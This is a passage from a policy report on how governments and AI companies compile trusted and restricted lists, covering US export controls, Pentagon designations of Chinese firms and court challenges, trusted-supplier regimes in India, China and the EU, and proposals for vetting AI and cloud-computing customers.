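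BIS expected the revocations to produce about 1,000 additional licence applications a year. But at the start of 2026, TSMC said that Commerce had granted its Nanjing plant an annual licence to receive controlled American goods, and Samsung and SK Hynix received similar licences, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*. These licences are closer to the companies' old arrangement than separate applications would have been, but they last for a shorter time. The VEU programme itself survived, and its section was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026.

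The main difference for the three chipmakers is that a plant under an annual licence loses access unless the government approves another year, whereas a plant with VEU status kept it until the committee voted to end it. Yearly renewal should reduce drift, because it gives officials a regular occasion to notice a change of ownership or use. It also gives them a yearly opportunity to ask the companies, whose working factories need American parts, for something unrelated to security.

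## When listing decisions were contested as political, 2018 to 2026

The best evidence on how politics affects such lists comes from trade and defence procurement. In these areas, presidents have bargained openly over restrictions, companies have sued over them, and economists have been able to compare thousands of decisions.

### ZTE and Huawei

In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. It agreed to a $1.19 billion penalty and a seven-year ban on buying American goods. The Commerce Department suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept its promises, but imposed it in April 2018. ZTE had assured officials that it had disciplined the employees responsible, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. The company relied on American chips, and within a month of the ban it had stopped its main operations.

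On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, that "too many jobs in China" had been lost, and that he had instructed Commerce to get it done. He added the next day that ZTE bought many parts from American companies, and that the matter reflected the wider trade negotiations and his relationship with Xi. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and fund a compliance team, chosen by Commerce, for ten years. Commerce lifted the ban in July.

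The decision to end the ban was political, even if the settlement's terms were sound. The settlement by itself looks like tough enforcement, and it left ZTE under closer supervision than before, but Trump promised relief before ZTE had accepted any of the terms. None of his reasons concerned whether the company would obey export law. The case is unusually clear because he announced those reasons in public.

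Huawei is a harder case. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, citing an indictment that accused it of breaking US sanctions on Iran. Days later the department issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones for 90 days, and it kept renewing the licence until August 2020. It said some rural American telephone companies ran on Huawei equipment and needed time to replace it. That is plausible, and it would explain the licence without any bargain with Beijing.

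Trump's remarks suggested that Huawei's listing was negotiable. In May 2019 he called the company "very dangerous" and then said that a trade deal might include it. After meeting Xi in Osaka that June, he said American companies could keep selling Huawei equipment that raised no great security problem, and Commerce later licensed some sales. But the January 2020 trade deal left Huawei on the list, and Commerce tightened its restrictions twice that year. A president's willingness to discuss a listing in trade talks is therefore weak evidence that he had the company listed to use in bargaining, though it is better evidence that listed companies will spend money trying to get their cases into the talks.

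### The affiliates rule

The Entity List has traditionally restricted only the companies it names, so a listed company could buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. In late September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule to close that gap. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, counting their stakes together. As National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains, holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed companies would be enough. The rule considered only ownership, so it would not automatically cover a company in which a listed parent held 49% and controlled the board.

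The rule would have reduced drift a good deal, because restrictions would have followed a change of ownership without waiting for a committee vote. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after it had been in force for about six weeks. Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronics.

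The rule did not return when the year ended. In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run for another two months, to 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) pointed out at the time that exporters did not know whether the rule would stay suspended too. On 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January as well. *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, notes that BIS did not change the rule itself, which will take effect after that date unless the bureau acts again.

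BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the 2018 export-control statute exempts such actions from the usual requirement for public notice and comment, and that BIS put off addressing the comments it had already received.

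BIS had justified the rule as a way to stop restricted companies operating through "legally distinct" affiliates. Nobody claimed in November 2025 that those affiliates had become safer, so the reason for the suspension was unrelated to them. The government has a respectable defence, because weapons makers also need rare earths, and a president may reasonably decide that securing the supply does more for national security than closing the subsidiary loophole for a year. The suspension also shows no sign of favouritism, since it covers every affiliate equally.

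The swap does show that Washington will trade away a security control for something unrelated to the companies it covers. A well-behaved subsidiary and a front company got the same relief on the same day, and if the truce collapses, both could lose it just as suddenly, even if they improve their conduct.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a defence law for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The list works as a deny-list for federal money, since the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may not sign contracts with listed companies, and the Department of Energy may not give them certain grants and loans. Investors and customers also read the list as a warning.

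The June 2026 edition named 188 companies, up from about 130, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. For Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, the Pentagon cited affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Since December 2024, the law has treated such affiliation as sufficient for listing, and defined it as "in close formal or informal association". John McEntee, a former Trump White House official, told reporters that by this logic Ford and GM would be American military companies. He lobbies for Tencent, which is also on the list, but the definition is indeed loose. If several hundred Chinese companies could meet it, it can't explain why officials picked these 188.

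The timing of the list also drew suspicion. On 7 October 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg told the congressional armed services committees that eight more companies belonged on it, including Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the drug-research firm WuXi AppTec. Perfil's *El Pentágono apunta a Alibaba, Baidu y BYD*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, dates it to about three weeks before the Busan truce. The letter reached the press that autumn, but the updated list took four months to appear. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon released an advance copy of a new list, and about an hour later the Federal Register, the government's official journal, took it down at the Pentagon's request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) gives that chronology; press accounts said the list was removed within minutes.

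The February version had dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. According to Mint, Bloomberg reported that a senior White House official immediately called the Pentagon to complain that it had overridden objections. National security officials had argued that removing the two firms before a planned summit with Xi might suggest that Washington no longer considered them a threat. They also feared that the change would help them at the expense of the American chipmaker Micron and its South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix. The final list, which the Pentagon published on 8 June, restored both companies and otherwise kept most of the February version.

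If Bloomberg's account is right, the White House intervened to keep two companies under restriction, and one of the reported reasons was security. Another was concern about Micron's market share, which is not a criterion in the law. Dropping the two chipmakers may itself have been the political act, and the phone call may have corrected it. The Pentagon did not publicly explain the withdrawal, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

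The eight-month gap between Feinberg's letter and the June list is also ambiguous. The Pentagon may have delayed the list to protect the truce. But a lapse in government funding disrupted the department's work that autumn, and it published the list less than a month after Trump visited Xi in Beijing, which would be odd timing if the aim was to please Xi.

### What a court will and won't examine

Several listed companies have sued, with mixed results.

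| Company | First listed | Main ruling so far | Effect on the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | January 2021 | Judge blocked the listing, March 2021 | Removed in May 2021 |
| DJI (drones) | October 2022 | Upheld in 2025; appeals court sent one finding back, August 2026 | Stayed on |
| Hesai (laser sensors) | January 2024 | Upheld in 2025; reversed for lack of notice, August 2026 | Stayed on |
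| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | June 2026 | Judge blocked the listing, August 2026 | Removed in November 2026 |
| Alibaba (e-commerce, cloud and AI) | June 2026 | Judge blocked a lobbying restriction, October 2026 | Stayed on |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a judge in these cases asks whether the department had "substantial evidence" that the company is a Chinese military company and whether it explained how that evidence led to its conclusion. Substantial evidence means only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and the judge does not decide for herself whether the company is a Chinese military company. Courts call their review "extremely deferential" in cases that involve both security and foreign affairs, because they believe officials understand such threats better than judges do.

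Two rules limit that deference. The court may consider only the reasons the department gave when it made the decision, so government lawyers can't offer new ones afterwards. The department must also describe its evidence accurately.

Xiaomi won under an older version of the law, after challenging a designation made in the last week of Trump's first term. The Pentagon had based the designation mainly on an award that the company's founder had received from a Chinese ministry, and on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. The judge considered this weak evidence. Hundreds of other Chinese entrepreneurs had received the same award, and a phone maker had to invest in 5G to keep selling phones.

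DJI's case shows that a court can accept a finding based on little public evidence. The Pentagon found that the company was knowingly receiving assistance through China's military planning apparatus. Its public evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving them.

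The Pentagon did worse on its second finding, that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. It had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. The lower court upheld the finding anyway, using arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the file. The appeals court reversed that part because nobody could tell whether those facts had played any part in the Pentagon's reasoning. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it, so DJI could lose because of evidence it never sees.

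DJI's argument closest to a charge of bias was that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, although they had the same recognition and made products with military uses. Garcia replied that there was no suggestion that the Secretary had ever considered those companies, and that the Secretary need not investigate every similar company in the world before listing one. This is a sensible rule for running a list. But the best way for outsiders to detect favouritism is to compare a listed company with its unlisted equivalents, and the ruling means that a court is unlikely to make that comparison unless the government has already made a decision about both.

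Hesai won on procedural grounds. After it sued, the Pentagon cancelled its listing in October 2024 and immediately relisted it, citing additional reasons and evidence that Hesai had not seen. In a decision four days after DJI's, Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final. The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties by spinning off assets. This made little sense for Hesai, which had been on the list since January 2024, though it might be a good argument for a company's first listing. The court would not let the Pentagon postpone the hearing on national security grounds alone, though those grounds may justify withholding classified material.

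DJI had also claimed a right to notice, but it lost because of how its lawyers framed the claim. They argued that the listing had shut DJI out of its trade, which was hard to maintain while DJI dominated the world drone market. Hesai instead cited its automatic exclusion from federal contracts, and the court accepted that without asking it to name a contract it wanted. DJI faced much the same exclusion but had not relied on it in its appeal. The right to notice may therefore help companies that claim it later more than it helped DJI. Those companies could include any American firm that loses federal work through a similar designation, as Anthropic did in 2026. Hesai still stayed on the list, because the judges sent the case back without cancelling the designation.

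### WuXi's 5.32 percent

WuXi's case is the most embarrassing for the Pentagon. Its report concluded that a Chinese state aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but the web page it cited listed WuXi shares as 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company, and that a 5.32% stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

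The other two grounds had a similar flaw. The Pentagon asserted that WuXi had conducted studies in partnership with universities under defence supervision and with a military hospital. But the Chinese government table it relied on named WuXi or its subsidiaries only as third-party laboratories, and most of the applicants for those studies were pharmaceutical companies. Judge James Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because the table named it as the applicant for a study at a hospital of one of those universities.

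The judge blocked the listing on 7 August 2026. By then, customers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors, and WuXi could not recover those losses from the government even if it won the whole case. The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November, citing the injunction, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon can still list the company again if it describes the evidence correctly and shows how that evidence meets the law.

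CNA's *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* reported that WuXi had called its designation "the product of political pressure". Boasberg did not rule on that claim, but the dates lend it some support. In October 2025, Feinberg told Congress that WuXi qualified, and the Pentagon published its one-sentence justification in February 2026, but the internal report behind the listing is dated 29 May. In *US judge’s halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the researcher Gao Lingyun calls this a "list-first, evidence-later" approach.

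Officials may have worked from earlier drafts, though, and they had an innocent reason to change their minds after leaving WuXi off the January 2025 list, because Congress had widened the criteria the month before. The errors don't show whether the decision was political, since an analyst can misread a fund's portfolio out of tiredness as easily as out of cynicism.

Lawsuits are a poor way to uncover officials' motives. A court would uphold a designation made to please a senator if officials had adequate evidence, and would overturn one made in good faith if they had misread the evidence. But a lawsuit can force the government to produce its file. WuXi sued after its May request for records received no useful answer, and the lawsuit gave it its first look at excerpts of the Pentagon's report.

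Listing also makes it harder for a company to lobby. The Pentagon may not contract with a company whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm, so lobbyists have a strong reason to drop listed clients. Alibaba parted with dozens of lobbyists after its designation, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October a federal judge in California blocked the government from applying the restriction to Alibaba's lobbyists, finding that the company was likely to win on free-speech grounds, but did not yet rule on the listing itself. Congress had some reason to keep listed companies' lobbyists away from defence contractors, but the restriction also makes it harder for a wrongly listed company to explain the mistake to the people who could correct it.

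### Who got tariff exemptions

Statistics can reveal a pattern that no single company's file would show, and the best study of this kind concerns tariffs. According to ProMarket, the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese imports in July 2018, and by September 2019 the tariffs covered nearly all of these imports, which were worth about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office said it would consider whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial plans.

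In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether political connections affected the outcome as well. They examined 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022 (about 15%), according to Reason. Companies were more likely to win an exemption if their political action committees (the funds through which American companies channel campaign money) had donated to Republicans, and less likely if they had donated to Democrats. Spending on lobbying also helped.

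Fotak and colleagues found that donating to Democrats hurt a company's chances of getting an exemption from a Republican administration. This matters because companies often defend political donations as a way to get a hearing, where they can explain why their product deserves an exemption. If donations only helped companies get a hearing, giving to Democrats might have done little good, but it should not have done harm. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. They used past donations, which reduces the worry that companies were giving money in response to the exemption process itself.

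This is strong evidence by the standards of the subject, but it has limits. Companies choose whom to support, and those that favour Democrats may differ from those that favour Republicans in what they import and how easily they could buy it elsewhere. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that applications meeting the stated criteria did better, and that politics only partly swayed the process. They also caution that their findings cover a single administration, because the Biden administration processed relatively few exemptions and the researchers were still obtaining its data.

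The study also cannot show which of the 1,022 approvals depended on politics. A company that gave to Republicans and received an exemption may have had an excellent application. The statistics are evidence of how the office behaved across thousands of decisions, and they justify examining individual decisions more closely.

An older study, *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013), found a more innocent kind of influence on bills in Congress to suspend tariffs on imported components between 1999 and 2006. In its model, companies influence legislators partly by showing how much protection is worth to them, both through what they say and through what they spend on lobbying. Even after accounting for lobbying expenditure, a suspension was less likely to pass when more domestic competitors objected to it. Legislators who listen to objections from affected companies are at least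 partly doing their job, so evidence that companies influence a decision is not enough to show corruption.

Neither study covers export licences or sanctions lists, and the tariff findings may not apply to them. Tariff exemptions mostly raise commercial questions, whereas listing decisions involve intelligence agencies and several departments that can object. Their involvement might restrain favouritism, or secrecy might make it easier. Researchers would struggle to find out which, because exporters' licence applications are confidential by law, while tariff applications were public. They would also need to compare companies that were similarly dangerous, and the government classifies much of the evidence of how dangerous each one was.

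## Trusted-supplier lists in India, China and the European Union, 2020 to 2026

Governments use export-control lists to decide who may buy their country's technology, because they worry about what customers will do with it. Since 2020, India, China and the European Union have also worked on lists to decide whose technology may go into their own phone networks, government offices and power grids. The worry in this case is that a supplier, or its government, will keep some control over the technology after delivery.

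### India's trusted sources

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. That December the Indian cabinet's security committee approved a directive under which the government lists "trusted sources" (vendors) and "trusted products" for telecoms. Since 15 June 2021, The NFA Post reported, any new device that operators connect to their networks must be a trusted product from a trusted source.

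The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a senior security official, runs the list. According to Etemaad Daily's *Cabinet accords approval for National Security Directive on Telecommunication Sector*, the cabinet also assigned the coordinator to choose which equipment the list covers and devise the method for approving it. A committee headed by the deputy national security adviser approves the results. It includes members from the ministries, two from industry and one independent expert.

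In India, vendors disclose who owns and directs them and where the critical parts of their products come from. Officials use this information to judge who could tamper with the equipment. They approve vendors and products separately, so they can refuse a trusted company's product because of a chip inside it. India uses a separate certification scheme to test whether equipment is technically sound.

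Operators log in to a government portal to see the list. The government hasn't published its detailed scoring method or the names of the vendors it has refused. In March 2021 operators were still pressing it to say whether Chinese vendors could take part in 5G, according to Tech Observer's *Cyber security watchdog NCSC clears uncertainty around telecom equipment imports* (2021). The government answered indirectly in May, when it approved 5G trials with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and an Indian state laboratory, but none from Huawei or ZTE. Indian operators then built their 5G networks without the two Chinese companies.

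The trusted list doesn't fully explain Huawei's exclusion, because the trials came a month before the list took effect and operators could already guess what officials wanted. Its secrecy also makes the exclusion hard to judge. The public record doesn't show whether Huawei failed on specific evidence about its products or officials decided that no Chinese company could pass.

The directive did not require operators to remove equipment they already had, which spared them a large expense and left the Chinese vendors some maintenance work. Compliance was patchy at first. In June 2022, a year after the portal opened, the telecoms department was still telling some licence holders to appoint a contact person for it, according to PSU Watch's *DoT amends rules; bars use of non-trusted telecom gear for network expansion*. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 now includes the power to require trusted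 sources, so the regime no longer depends only on licence conditions.

### China's approved processors

China's main list covers processors, operating systems and databases judged "secure and reliable". The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published the first results in December 2023. It assesses each product and its developer on core technology, security safeguards and the ability to keep developing the product. Results are valid for three years. In the same month, the finance and industry ministries issued purchasing standards that direct government bodies to computers with approved processors and operating systems.

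All 18 processors on the first list came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker Phytium, which were both on the US Entity List at the time. American officials had listed them partly because they were useful to the Chinese state. Chinese officials would trust them for much the same reason, so the two governments could agree on the facts and still reach opposite decisions.

The Chinese list also includes processors from Hygon, which developed its chips from technology licensed from the American company AMD, so approved designs need not be wholly Chinese. The main criterion seems to be whether a Chinese organisation can design, make, supply and maintain the product without foreign permission. That is a reasonable concern for a country whose suppliers the US government can cut off, but meeting the criterion is little evidence that a processor has fewer security flaws than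 one from Intel.

Purchasing decisions outside the list follow similar reasoning. ECFR's *Secure and controllable* describes a June 2025 tender in which a Chinese state-owned utility sought to replace the control systems of 67 wind turbines in Hebei. The turbines were neither broken nor outdated, but their controllers came from Europe. Other lists are promotional but easy to confuse with security approvals. Phytium (2026) announced in January that one of its server processors had entered a government catalogue of 263 innovations from centrally owned state companies. A place in that catalogue helps a product find customers, but it isn't a result from the evaluation centre.

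China's treatment of AI chips has been less settled. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a government purchasing list for the first time. Foreign chips needed approval from both Beijing and Washington. In late December, Nvidia hoped to deliver its H200 chips to Chinese customers by the lunar new year, but China had not yet approved them, according to ChinaAET (2025). In May 2026, an official of the state planning agency said it was guiding Chinese models to work better with Chinese chips, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026). Such guidance can influence a developer as strongly as a list does, but it gives the developer no published criteria to meet.

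### Registering a model in China

Since August 2023, China has also required developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule exempts models that a company or laboratory develops and uses without offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes a list of the services it has registered, but not of those it has refused.

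Developers have to assess their own models before they apply. Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time, and should refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. These thresholds are unusually concrete for a trusted list. But the first risk listed in the standard is content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, before privacy, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing.

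A designation can be political even when the regulator follows its published rules. A Chinese regulator that refuses a model for producing criticism of the Communist Party is applying a published criterion, so any objection has to be to the criterion itself. A test for arbitrary decisions will therefore not catch a censorship regime that applies its rules consistently.

Registration remains in force, and regulators have been adding rules for particular kinds of service. The most recent covers human-like AI companions. Five agencies published it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, the date 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 reported when it was published.

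### Europe's high-risk suppliers

The EU began by encouraging member states, in a 2020 "toolbox" of 5G security measures, to assess suppliers and restrict the "high-risk" ones. By January 2026 some countries had still not removed equipment from high-risk suppliers because replacing it was expensive, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). Spain cancelled a fibre-optic contract with Telefónica over the use of Huawei equipment but awarded Chinese companies other contracts for sensitive security infrastructure, according to News Ghana's *Spain Resists EU Power to Bar Chinese Tech Suppliers*.

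On 20 January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing advice with binding rules. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act (CSA2) covers 18 critical sectors, including cloud services and semiconductors. Under the procedure De Lara describes in *Securing Europe Without Sacrificing Regulatory Certainty*, the Commission or at least three member states would start a joint risk assessment. The Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, identify the "key ICT assets" in each sector, and list high-risk suppliers based on where they are established and who owns or controls them.

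A listed supplier would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, and the Commission could make its customers remove its equipment. Mobile operators would have 36 months to replace key components. An operator that broke the rules could be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*. *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the designations "sanctions-like".

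The proposal gave suppliers more procedural protection than India's directive. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission would share its preliminary findings and hear the supplier before deciding, and a listed supplier could ask for a reassessment if it submitted evidence of significant changes in its structure. A change of ownership could therefore get a company off the list, but fixing its software might not be enough.

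According to CMS's *The CSA2*, the criteria for designating a country include laws on the advance reporting of software flaws, a lack of legal remedies, and hacking groups that the state supports or tolerates. These all concern the country's government. Manufacturers with links to a designated country would generally become high-risk suppliers, though they could seek an exemption.

### How the country list fell

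Huawei objected that the plan would exclude suppliers by country of origin "rather than factual evidence and technical standards". Spain wanted objective technical criteria, with each country making the final decision. Several member states also questioned whether the EU had the power to pass such rules, since national security is the responsibility of national governments. An adviser to the EU's top court had recently taken a similar view of that division of powers in a separate case, *Elisa Eesti*, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*.

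In the last week of November 2026, the member states dropped the bill's power to designate countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, cites Politico in attributing the decision to fear of Chinese retaliation. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), which retells the Politico report in more detail, quotes Dutch comments urging governments to consider possible retaliation and notes that the EU and China had just reached a deal on electric cars. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the bill, called the retreat "absolutely unacceptable".

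The retreat resembles the US government's suspension of the affiliates rule, since nobody suggested in either case that the risk from China had fallen. But the American rule was already in force, whereas European legislators were still choosing which powers to create and were entitled to consider the consequences. The doubts about the EU's legal authority were also real, and would have given cautious governments a reason to drop the clause even without a threat from China.

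Under the bill, which is not yet law, the Commission could still ban or remove technology from particular companies. Regulators would consider "non-technical risks" from foreign countries when assessing each sector. This might produce better decisions, since officials would have to make a case about a named company, or officials might reach the same judgement about China less publicly. The result depends largely on how fully the final text requires them to explain their decisions. Member states have also sought a more flexible deadline than 36 months, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

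The Commission has meanwhile also used country of origin in solar power, moving against Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean suppliers of inverters (the devices that feed power from solar panels into the grid). Agence Europe's *European Commission’s decision to exclude suppliers of photovoltaic panel inverters* reports that the Commission didn't want to wait for the new Act, because someone with remote access to the inverters could shut down a country's grid.

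### Who may host Europe's data

Technical certification was meant to be a more neutral way to establish trust. Under the existing 2019 Cybersecurity Act, a supplier can voluntarily have its product or service certified against a common European standard. Seven member states complained in a paper reported by Tar and Bertuzzi (2025) that the system had produced one scheme in the six years to December 2025.

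Political disputes delayed the EU's certification scheme for cloud providers as much as engineering problems did. France wanted the highest level of certification to require a European headquarters and protection from foreign law, but the Netherlands and several other countries resisted. A 2024 draft removed these requirements, which angered European companies such as Airbus and OVHcloud. The EU had still not adopted the scheme at the end of 2025.

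France had a serious argument based on the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Under the act, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. Auditing the provider's security does not remove that obligation. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had not happened.

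A rule requiring cloud providers to have their headquarters in Europe would exclude an American provider with excellent security and could favour a European one whose security is only adequate. It would also move business from American companies to European ones, so some of the people who argue for it on security grounds would benefit from it. France's national scheme, SecNumCloud, tests for foreign control more directly by limiting non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, passed in December 2025 with a cloud built on Google's technology. The scheme can therefore admit American software while keeping the operator under French control, although Google still plays an important part in maintaining the service.

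What "sovereignty" requires is still undecided. In November 2025, France and Germany launched a task force to define European digital sovereignty and build the definition into rules for each sector, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). Armangau (2026) reported that CSA2's supplier rules would also cover data centres and cloud services, so the dispute may move there. This matters for AI because the EU AI Act provides powers to inspect models but does not determine who may host them.

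### When origin stands in for evidence

| | India's trusted sources | China's secure-and-reliable list | EU's proposed high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Security coordinator and committee | State evaluation centre | European Commission |
| By what criteria? | Ownership and source of parts; full method unpublished | Core technology, safeguards, continued development | Foreign influence, ownership and control |
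| On what evidence? | Vendor's disclosures | Evaluation of product and developer | Joint risk assessment |
| For how long? | No fixed term announced | Three years | Until reassessment |
| With what appeal? | None announced with the directive | None in the published results | Hearing first; reassessment and EU courts later |

China's list comes closest to using origin as a qualification, since much of its purpose is to reward control from within the country. Under the EU's original plan, a company's origin would have counted against it unless the company could rebut that presumption. In India, the exclusion of Chinese vendors is visible only in the outcome. The US system of sorting countries into tiers for chip sales is similar to these policies.

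A supplier's country of origin is sometimes good evidence of risk. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required manufacturers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, which could give state hackers a head start. The rule binds even honest Chinese companies, and a buyer can't tell from a company's clean record what it would do under orders in a crisis. A technical certificate is also limited evidence, because it covers only the version of the product that the laboratory tested, and a supplier with remote access can change the product the following week.

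Rules based on country of origin treat every product from a country alike. A joint letter from European industry groups, including telecoms operators, carmakers and cloud providers, proposes a narrower rule. According to InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026), the groups would allow restrictions based on a supplier's identity only for components that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation. The signatories buy the equipment, so they would save money under such a rule. But the rule fits the danger well, because a supplier can carry out a foreign government's orders only if it still has some way to affect the equipment.

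In the same letter, the groups warn that excluding open AI models by country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU. Under their rule, a Chinese model that a European hospital downloads and runs on its own machines would probably be exempt from a ban based on origin, because the developer can no longer access it. The ban would still apply if the model ran on the developer's servers in China. The rule is less convincing for a fault that the developer trained into the model before release, since such a fault doesn't depend on later access. A hospital would have to test the model for it, and current tests can't reliably rule one out.

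## Vetting customers and users: research proposals and company programmes, 2022 to 2026

Trusted-supplier lists protect buyers from their suppliers, but a company whose AI model can break into computers must decide which customers it can trust with the model. Researchers began publishing detailed proposals for vetting customers in 2022, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes that resemble several of them.

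### Structured access

Shevlane (*Structured Access*, 2022) proposed that developers keep potentially dangerous models on their own servers and let customers use them only through an online interface. Controls would determine who may use a model and for what, and stop users from escaping those limits by retraining or copying it.

Shevlane illustrates the alternative with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This did little to separate good uses from bad ones, because users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, and after that they could use it however they liked.

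Under structured access, the developer would compile the list of users, judging them largely by what they planned to do with the model. It could, for instance, refuse anyone who wanted to use its language model to diagnose patients. OpenAI was already approving the users of its GPT-3 models and the applications that outside programmers built on them.

An obvious objection is that controlling access gives AI companies a great deal of power, and they have a commercial interest in how they use it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, or a central repository could host many developers' models and decide who gets what access. He also doubts that making a technology widely available spreads power evenly. Widely available handcuffs mostly help the police, for example, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

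That second reply is weak for cyber security, because a volunteer who maintains free software can use a flaw-finding model on it without having authority over anybody. Wider access would therefore help someone with little power. The suggestion of outside rules is better, but somebody has to write them, and four years later AI companies were still setting most of their own access criteria.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing

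In October 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent the same chips through the cloud. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed closing this gap by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers.

The government would first set a threshold for the total number of computing operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, and reviewing the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out when a customer was nearing the threshold without looking at its data.

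A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove that it was a registered company and identify its directors and owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. It would also describe in general terms what it would use the computing for. The cloud company would check these details against official registers and record whether it granted or refused the request.

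The cloud company would also report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. The profile could include being on the Entity List, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing than leading models normally need. Separately, the Commerce Department could change its export rules to require a licence for renting computing above the threshold to a company on the Entity List. The government would therefore write the deny-list and the cloud company would apply it. Unlike a chip seller, the cloud company could withdraw the computing at any time.

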